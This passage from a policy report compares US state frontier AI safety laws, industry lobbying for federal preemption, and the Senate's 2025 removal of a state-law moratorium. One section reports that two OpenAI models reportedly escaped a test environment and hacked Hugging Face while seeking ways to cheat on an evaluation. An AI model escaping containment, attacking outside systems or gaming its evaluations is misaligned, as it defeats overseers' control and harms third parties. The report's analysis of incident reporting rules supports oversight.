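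| Prevent harm or disclose | Prevent: reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Disclose: publish a framework and follow it | Prevent: safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | Disclose in detail and follow the framework | Disclose and follow the framework, from 2028 |
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | None | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours† | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
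| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; only for harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability and court orders | Damages†; injunctions before harm† | No new liability for harm; employees can sue over retaliation | Injunctions; no new right for private parties to sue | No new right for private parties to sue | No new right for private parties to sue |

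New York's original penalty limits were $10 million and $30 million, which are 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the cost of the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered. SB 1047 used the same percentages, so its limits would have been higher for more expensive models. All three states now limit the fine for a first violation to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that these laws can fine. The threat of bad publicity is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

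### An incident that tests the definitions

The deadlines in the table are much stricter in New York and Illinois than in California, but they apply only to events that each law counts as incidents. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

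Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither category fits the attack on Hugging Face as OpenAI described it, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. Under the one remaining category, developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether this category applied.

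The original RAISE Act covered more events, including a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Two models that break out of a test environment and attack another company would very probably have qualified. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes its definition from California, as does SB 315. New York's lawmakers kept their 72-hour deadline but dropped many of the events it would have covered.

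On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both requests address weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack had exposed. A week later, the company backed a California bill on children's use of chatbots in a letter titled *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

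Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newcomers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the protections might be needed anyway. His worry applies only if California extends the rules to smaller companies, because with the present $500 million threshold, OpenAI's proposal would mostly burden rivals such as Google, which can afford it.

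### Paperwork or growing duties

One reading of these laws is that the industry turned binding duties into paperwork. Governors rejected the duty to prevent harm in both bills that contained it, and no state has enacted such a duty since. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly required them to continue. The veto also affected New York, because it led to SB 53, which Hochul then used to replace the state's stronger bill.

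The second reading is that the industry lost the argument over whether states should regulate frontier AI. In 2024, OpenAI told Wiener to leave the matter to the federal government. Two years later, three states had frontier laws, and OpenAI supported the strictest of them. Lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The laws also reach beyond those states because they apply to any developer whose models are available to users there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm also cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

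Almost every new statute has expanded disclosure or outside checking, from California's frameworks to New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits. But no state has revived SB 1047's proposed power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Companies have had less reason to fight the newer laws because they can still decide for themselves whether to release a model, so OpenAI's support for SB 315 does not show that it would now accept SB 1047.

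The new duties are more than paperwork, so the first reading is too dismissive. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and an employee who reports the violation has legal protection in California and will have it in Illinois from 2027. A published plan could also help someone who sues after a disaster, because it would record which dangers the company had foreseen and what it had promised to do about them.

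It is harder to say how much of this the industry caused. Newsom asked for a law based on evidence, his experts recommended transparency, and Wiener wrote a bill that Newsom would sign. The companies did not need to influence each of those decisions if legislators had already learned from the veto which duties to leave out. New York lawmakers included one of those duties in their bill anyway, and Hochul made them remove it.

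## The case for one national rule, and who made it

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it asked California to leave frontier AI regulation to the federal government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already proposed restricting AI regulation in every state. In May 2024, he called for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI regulation, twelve days after Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law and eight days after the California Senate first passed SB 1047. The following week, Thierer (2024) presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

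### The learning period

The original version, quoted in Lichfield's *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", along with "confusing" state and local rules. It would have restricted federal regulators as well as the states.

Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, told a House committee that the pause would give new kinds of AI time to develop, especially at small firms and in open-source projects, and give officials time to find out which problems needed new rules. Older laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product recalls would still apply. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, as SB 1047 would have done.

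Thierer would have preferred Congress to preempt state barriers outright, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework. A moratorium would let Congress stop the states from regulating without having to agree on one. His critics shared that doubt but concluded that the states had to act because nobody else would.

Thierer's two precedents suggest that such pauses can last a long time. In 1998 Congress barred state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on internet commerce, and in 2016 it made the ban permanent. A 2004 law restraining federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight does not expire until 2028. Both were much narrower than a ban on state AI rules. The first covered only taxes, and he describes the second as a limit on federal regulators, not on states.

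By February 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor, was interested in a temporary moratorium on state regulation. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, its head of AI policy, Perault (2025), noted that a bipartisan House task force had discussed the idea, and he listed its advantages. He wanted Congress to make any rules on how companies design and build models, while states enforced their existing laws on crime, consumer protection and civil rights.

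### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan, a statement of the administration's AI policy.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily give a single federal office information about their models and access to them. In exchange, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. OpenAI justified this by citing the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. It acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

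OpenAI's offer was better than a bare moratorium in one respect, because only participating companies would have received the protection. But it did not specify any safety measures participants would have to take, so a company might have escaped a state's binding duties by agreeing to little more than regular meetings.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, calling this "properly a federal prerogative". Google wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI only where "demonstrably necessary", building on existing rules for each sector. It offered to help develop standards for the national security risks of frontier models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Google as saying that developers should not "bear responsibility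 for misuse by customers or end users", though they should give deployers the documentation needed to comply with the law.

Meta used most of its submission to defend open models, which it said the United States needed to beat China. It also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It encouraged federal agencies to use open models, which would have helped Meta as much as the government. Press accounts of the submission mention no new duty that Meta was willing to accept.

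Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* for Andreessen Horowitz. They asked for federal leadership on AI models and left states the job of "policing harmful conduct within their borders". Like Andrew Ng the year before, they wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI. They opposed burdensome rules on model development but accepted that Congress might need to fill gaps in existing law.

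The companies did not all want the same things, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Anthropic asked for federal testing of powerful models, tighter controls on chip exports and more electricity, and PYMNTS lists no request for preemption among Anthropic's main proposals. Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase, which mostly use AI in their own businesses, asked Congress to override state laws.

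### Testing the patchwork argument

Supporters of a national rule argue that the costs of complying with different state laws add up and hurt small firms most. They also argue that the strictest state ends up setting policy for the whole country, and that this helps China.

To show that state laws differed, supporters of a single national rule usually cited a count of bills, most of which never passed. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* quoted Thierer on a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws", but reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were in force.

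The totals also depend on what each count includes. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* covers everything related to AI, including study groups and funding. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers bills that could affect companies' development or use of AI. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a still narrower count by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which leaves out rules for a single industry or for government.

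| Source of the count | Bills included | Introduced in 2025 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP, up to July | General rules for private organizations | 56 | 6 |

Even among the laws that passed, few bind model developers. Of the 136 enacted by November, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 65 dealt with deepfakes and only 26 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers. Four of those 26 placed broad duties on developers, and only one of the four, California's SB 53, was a frontier safety law. New York's RAISE Act became the second frontier safety law in December. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* and estimated that at most about 40 a year matter for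 frontier development. He expected the vast majority of those to fail.

Adler also asked critics to point to state laws that contradict each other, since rules can differ without conflicting. The frontier laws mostly do not conflict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that they share core requirements for published safety frameworks, risk assessments and safeguards. They differ more on outside audits and reporting deadlines, but a developer that meets the strictest version will usually satisfy the others.

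Thierer's complaint about definitions is more persuasive for AI discrimination bills, which define terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" differently. Those bills could have created a real patchwork for banks and employers, but none became law in 2025. Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest, and Colorado's legislature postponed its law until June 2026.

### What compliance costs

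The cost figures in the debate are projections, and none isolates the cost of following different laws in different states. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study that found compliance makes up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. If that figure is right, it is an argument against heavy regulation at any level of government, because a federal law with the same duties would cost just as much.

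The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for preemption, analyzed what comprehensive AI rules would cost if applied nationwide. In presenting that analysis, Jordan Crenshaw also cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute (2025) that Colorado's law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. The institute studied the effects on developers and deployers and mostly left out consumers, so the projection largely omits any benefit to people whom an algorithm would otherwise have wrongly refused a job or a loan. The institute also published the study before the law took effect, so it could not measure actual costs.

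California's official assessment of its rules on automated decisions gave a lower estimate. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, the assessment assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, for a first-year cost of $21,874 to $32,810. The assessors based the number of hours partly on their own judgment.

Costs like these fall hardest on smaller firms. A bill of $30,000 is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $30 million a year, but 0.0001 percent for one that earns $30 billion. Perault adds that large platforms may have hundreds of lawyers, while some startups have none and would have to take engineers away from their product. If ten states passed different rules on automated decisions, a small company selling in all of them might well stop selling in some.

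This argument does not apply to the frontier laws. Both versions of New York's RAISE Act set thresholds that exempt most startups from its main duties, though policy experts at Engine, a group that represents startups, told S&P Global that the act would make it harder for startups to build AI products. A startup could still lose out if a large developer passed on its costs or withheld a model, but that indirect effect is likely to be small because the main duty is to publish a safety plan and follow it. The App Association conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact of state laws "remains uncertain".

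### The strictest state, and China

Thierer calls California's influence the "Sacramento Effect" and warned in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that American companies could be squeezed between California and the European Union. Andreessen Horowitz also warns, in *Who Regulates AI*, that California, New York, Texas or Florida could each set the rules for the nation. Both are largely right about frontier models, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily have an outside auditor check only the Illinois version.

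But if the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, companies have one set of rules to follow, not 50. The remaining objection is that this is undemocratic, because California's legislators may decide what a developer must do before a Texan, who can't vote for them, can use its model. That is a serious concern, though the most influential states have not been especially strict so far. CSIS finds that the most demanding frontier bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

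The claim about China relied heavily on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came close to the best American ones in January 2025. Perault wrote that its release showed the danger of foreign competition was "our current reality". But state regulation cannot explain DeepSeek's success, because no state frontier law was in force at the time. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 four months earlier. OpenAI listed American state laws among several advantages for China, along with Beijing's ability to marshal resources quickly and its disregard for copyright, but did not estimate how much each mattered. Platformer observes that both OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of it.

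OpenAI had a better point about enforcement, which is easier against an American company than a Chinese one. The frontier laws that passed may worsen this imbalance, because a Chinese developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of their requirements. But there is little sign so far that these laws have held American developers back. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by April Anthropic had a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. A law as demanding as SB 1047 might have had a larger effect, but no state has enacted one.

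### The case for letting states act

Opponents of preemption reply that states legislate because Congress does not. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Thierer's own doubts about whether Congress could agree on a framework support this argument. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) notes that the laws at risk include those of Republican Utah and Texas as well as California and New York.

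States can also correct their mistakes sooner than Congress can. New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months of signing it, and California replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with a lighter bill in a year. Colorado is a mixed example. Its legislators delayed the state's law before it took effect, but they did so after failing to agree on how to fix it, which left businesses unsure what to prepare for. Congress has passed only narrow AI statutes and might be just as slow to amend a general one, so companies and consumers might have to live with a bad federal rule for a long time.

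Lichfield argues that if lawmakers want a learning period, they could hardly do better than to let 50 states experiment at once. Comparing results between neighboring states works well for rules on how people use AI, such as limits on deepfakes in elections, but less well for rules on training. If California's safety rules change how a company builds its only frontier model, people in Nevada get the same model, so there is no unregulated version to compare it with. Lichfield accepts this difference and would support a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain developers, but the one before the House was much broader.

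The most direct objection is that banning state laws without a federal rule leaves a gap in regulation. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the 2025 proposal would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return at the federal level". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's death, told Congress that the proposal would let companies release dangerous products with impunity.

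Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, answers that fraud, discrimination and negligence would stay illegal whether or not someone used AI. He is right, so "impunity" is too strong a word. But most of those laws help people only after they have been hurt, and they do not require developers to publish a safety plan or report that a model has escaped a test environment. That would leave a real gap for frontier models, whose worst harms might be too large to compensate.

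### How the companies divided

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised the idea of a moratorium at a Senate hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him it was hard to imagine how the company could comply with "50 different sets of regulation". No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, so Altman was describing a possible future problem.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in *The New York Times* on 5 June. He argued that it was too blunt for a technology that might change the world within two years, and that without a federal plan it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and wrote that this law could supersede state laws once Congress had passed it. Amodei and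 Altman both accepted the idea of a single national standard, but Amodei wanted a binding federal rule before the states gave up their powers. OpenAI's March submission had offered only a voluntary program.

Lobbying continued after the moratorium's defeat, and by August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were all pressing the White House and Congress again to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The industry also praised a White House framework that called for Congress to preempt state laws on developer liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported in March.

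OpenAI has since changed its position the most. In 2026 it supported the Illinois audit law and asked California to strengthen SB 53. This is compatible with wanting a national rule, because similar state laws would also spare OpenAI the 50 sets of regulation that Altman feared. Anthropic has supported the frontier laws in all three states. In 2025 it also published a proposed transparency law that would cover only the largest developers and could be used at either state or federal level. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal, unlike the state laws, did not include measures to protect model weights from theft.

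Andreessen Horowitz still wants federal control of model development, but it now offers more in return. In March 2025, it opposed burdensome rules on building models. That December, the firm published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which included a national transparency standard for models and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

Google and Meta have shifted less in their positions on state laws. But Google has joined the kind of voluntary program that OpenAI proposed in 2025. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. CSIS's list of companies with such agreements does not include Meta. The government has thus obtained much of the access that OpenAI offered, but Congress has not passed the preemption that OpenAI wanted in exchange.

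## The 2025 moratorium and the Senate vote to remove it

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Unlike Thierer's original proposal, the House version did not restrict federal regulators. It also covered far more than frontier safety laws.

### What the House passed

The House text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have started when the bill became law. States could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced them until 2035.

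The definition of an automated decision system was especially broad. It covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Credit scoring fits that definition, and an insurer's formula for setting premiums might too, even if neither involves what most people would call AI.

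The House exempted laws that mainly help companies deploy AI, for example by speeding up permits. To qualify, a law also could not impose requirements on AI unless federal law imposed them too or they came from a general law that treated comparable systems without AI the same way. Because the drafters joined these conditions with "and", the exemption, read literally, would have covered a general consumer protection law only if its main purpose was to promote AI, which is hardly ever true of such laws. A court might have avoided that result by holding that a general law does not "regulate" AI.

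Before the House vote, the drafters limited the ban to AI that had entered interstate commerce and exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A state could still have prosecuted people under a criminal law for making sexual deepfakes, but it could not have fined a developer for failing to publish a safety framework.

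The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI but contained no federal rules for developers. Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Even the trade group TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had suggested a narrower moratorium in its comments on the AI Action Plan. It would have covered only state laws about developing frontier models, and only until the country adopted national standards.

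### Why Republicans used a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures, requires only a simple majority. Republicans could therefore pass the moratorium without Democratic votes even if three of their own senators opposed it, because Vice President JD Vance could break a 50–50 tie.

The disadvantage of reconciliation is the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, which is meant to keep non-budget policy out of budget bills. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous". The Center for American Progress explains that a provision is extraneous if it does not affect the budget, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on procedure, and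 waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

The House version was unlikely to pass this test. The ban on enforcing state laws would not have cost or saved the federal government money, and it was not a condition of receiving the $500 million, which went to a federal department. Jason Van Beek, who was a Senate aide for two decades and now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete that he had thought preemption was too clearly a matter of policy to survive.

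Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on 5 June. Instead of banning state AI regulation outright, it offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure on the condition that they pause regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Cruz added the money to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that pays states to extend internet access.

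Cruz's version relied on an exception for conditions attached to spending. According to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of a federal payment, and a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could qualify. The parliamentarian accepted the provision on 21 June. Van Beek was shocked. Vance and John Cornyn, the other Republican senator from Texas, had predicted it would fail.

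To get past the Byrd rule, Cruz had replaced the ban with a condition on new federal money, which states could decline. Utah's share of BEAD was $317 million, and it would have received about $3.7 million of the new money if Congress had divided it in the same proportions. Utah could have turned down that sum and kept enforcing its AI laws, at least as Cruz described the program.

The offer was also least tempting to the states whose laws most worried the industry. Obsolete calculated that Montana's BEAD money equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's, a similar amount, equaled 0.3 percent. New York could easily have turned down its share of the extra $500 million and carried on with the RAISE Act. Rural, mostly Republican states had more reason to accept, but fewer of them were regulating AI developers.

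### Whether the older broadband money was at risk

The condition would have had much more force if it also applied to the original $42.45 billion. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said it did. Cruz said it applied only to the new $500 million.

The disagreement arose because the bill amended two parts of the BEAD statute. One amendment applied the moratorium to money that the Commerce Department awarded after the bill became law. The other let the department take back grants from a state that was "not in compliance", without distinguishing between old money and new. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that a state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its whole BEAD grant. For Utah, accepting the new money would have meant risking $317 million to gain less than $4 million.

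They also saw a danger for states that refused the new money. The department could already take back grants for poor performance or wasteful spending. If it then awarded that money again, the moratorium would apply to the new award.

Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that the bill would freeze the entire program. The department had awarded the money to the states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. In her reading, a state could not do so until it certified that it was following the moratorium. Utah would have had to stop enforcing its law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, or leave its broadband projects unbuilt.

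The parliamentarian reopened her decision on 26 June. According to Obsolete, Cruz's committee then changed the text so that states risked their existing funding only if they accepted some of the new money. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) that Cantwell still disputed this on 30 June. After the change, Cruz had the stronger argument on whether a state could safely decline the new money. But Cantwell was right that a state that accepted it could lose far more than it gained, and a committee fact sheet promoting the program did not mention that risk.

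Companies could probably also have enforced the moratorium. Bullock and Arnold compared its wording with that of a federal airline deregulation law, which the Supreme Court let airlines use in 1992 to block state enforcement. A state that took the money might therefore have faced lawsuits from AI companies even if the Commerce Department was satisfied with its conduct. In their later memo, they argued that a company's right to sue created a second problem under the Byrd rule, because it is not a condition of a grant between the federal government and a state.

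The link to broadband funding also bothered people who wanted a pause. In *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium*, a scholar at ICLE, a free-market research center, wrote that badly designed state AI laws should be paused, but that using broadband money to do it would set a bad precedent.

### Objections from Republican states

The House had passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Members were voting on the whole budget bill, and some had not noticed the moratorium, so the vote does not show that a majority of the House wanted it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted on 3 June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat the bill. She threatened to vote against the bill when it returned from the Senate if it still contained the moratorium.

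Most of the opposition formed after the House vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. In early June, 260 state legislators, including at least one from every state, signed a letter against the moratorium. Attorneys general from both parties also objected. Cantwell's office counted 40, while Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee counted 37.

Many of the Republican state lawmakers who opposed the moratorium had recently passed AI laws of their own. Texas had just enacted a broad AI statute, and State Senator Angela Paxton complained that Cruz, her own senator, would stop Texas from enforcing protections against AI-generated child pornography. The Texas Tribune (2025) quotes her calling the provision "federal overreach". Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work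 for Google, as saying that ten years was "a lifetime in technology".

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill and shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but objected that Congress would suspend their laws while waiting for federal rules that nobody had written. They also said that hiding such a change in a budget bill was "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". They mentioned Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure law.

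The letter put pressure on 32 of the 53 Republican senators, including Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota. They represented the 17 states whose governors had signed, and each now had to choose between Cruz and a governor of their own party. The governors of Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican states, did not sign, though Florida's Ron DeSantis criticized the measure separately.

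Outside government, the opponents ranged from the Teamsters union and the NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to lawmakers, WPLN reported.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn was the Republican Cruz most needed to win over. On the day of the House vote, she had objected that the moratorium would endanger Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She also wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material. On 25 June, she wrote to Thune asking him to remove the provision, and Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed her letter.

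Over the following weekend, she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also listed the kinds of "generally applicable" laws that states could still enforce, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

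That condition may have defeated the purpose of the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, on the evening of 29 June, that the ELVIS Act deals almost entirely with AI systems and their outputs, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A company could have argued that this was disproportionate by definition. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the compromise would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and that companies would go to court over it in any case.

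Supporters read the same words differently. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason that the longer list made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* likewise described the change as simply naming more types of exempt law. A judge might have agreed, since there would be little point in listing laws on voice and likeness if almost none could qualify. Still, Tennessee would have had to win that argument in court before it could rely on its statute.

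The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected more broadly that the burden test also seemed to apply to common law, the body of rules judges have built up on matters such as negligence and fraud. A person injured by an AI product might have had to show that an ordinary negligence claim did not burden the developer too much. Arnold and Bullock thought common law would probably pass the test because it is general by nature, but the earlier version had no such test.

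| | House text | Cruz's revised text | Blackburn–Cruz amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Every state | States that took some of the new $500 million | States that took some of the new $500 million |
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| State laws still enforceable | Laws that help AI deployment; criminal laws; general laws, in doubtful wording | Laws that help AI deployment; general laws | The same, with child safety and likeness laws named, but only without an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
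| Outcome | Passed the House, 215–214 | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 | Withdrawn before a vote |

### The collapse of the deal

On the morning of Monday 30 June, the moratorium seemed likely to pass. The Senate was starting a "vote-a-rama", a marathon session in which senators can force votes on an unlimited number of amendments to a budget bill. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen describes what happened next, mostly from the accounts of two conservative activists who fought the deal. Mike Davis, a lawyer with connections to the White House, persuaded Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to devote part of his show to attacking it. Davis says that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times during the campaign.

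Bannon also spoke to Blackburn that morning and told her his audience would support her if she abandoned the compromise. She abandoned it around 8 p.m., saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need those provisions the most". About an hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, co-sponsored it.

It is unclear how much of this was Bannon's doing. Blackburn's office denied that he had persuaded her, and he and Davis had reason to claim credit. Van Beek, whose organization also opposed the moratorium, told Nguyen that their account was basically right. But Blackburn was hearing similar criticism from others that day. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the compromise without consulting it, and songwriters, unions and a coalition of more than 130 organizations all urged the Senate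 to reject it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects their statements, several of which repeat Arnold and Bullock's point about the burden test.

Trump could still have rescued the deal by endorsing it publicly. Cruz told the Senate that the president had privately called it "a terrific agreement." According to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Davis says he urged Trump to stay neutral, despite pressure from White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., but none came.

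Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed the provision and the $500 million. Cruz had already withdrawn the compromise, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) shows, so senators were voting on the ten-year version. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) therefore wrongly describes the final text as a five-year freeze. Later that day, the Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

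### What the 99–1 vote measured

The vote reflected what senators were willing to put on record once the moratorium had lost. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against removing it. He was opposing every amendment on principle, according to Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, so his vote was not clearly a vote for the moratorium.

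Axios reported that Cruz suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Republicans who had been ready to support the compromise then had nothing to gain from defending a lost provision that their governors and many of their voters disliked.

It is more useful to know how many Republicans would have voted to remove the moratorium while it could still have passed. Five days before the vote, Axios calculated in *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) that removal would need four Republican votes if all 47 Democrats supported it.

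Five Republicans had clearly opposed the moratorium by the time the Senate voted. Hawley had promised to get it out of the bill. Paul told The Texas Tribune that he would support an amendment to remove it. He had said earlier that he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do", according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). The Texas Tribune also listed Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the moratorium's most ardent opponents. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the amendment. Cornyn, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had expressed concerns but had not said how they would vote.

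The best estimate is therefore five, with a plausible range of four to eight. The low end is four because Johnson's position is the least certain. Nguyen described the Senate as unofficially deadlocked until Collins joined Blackburn, Hawley and Paul in opposing the moratorium, and she did not include Johnson among the opponents.

| Republicans voting to remove it | Result with all 47 Democrats |
|---|---|
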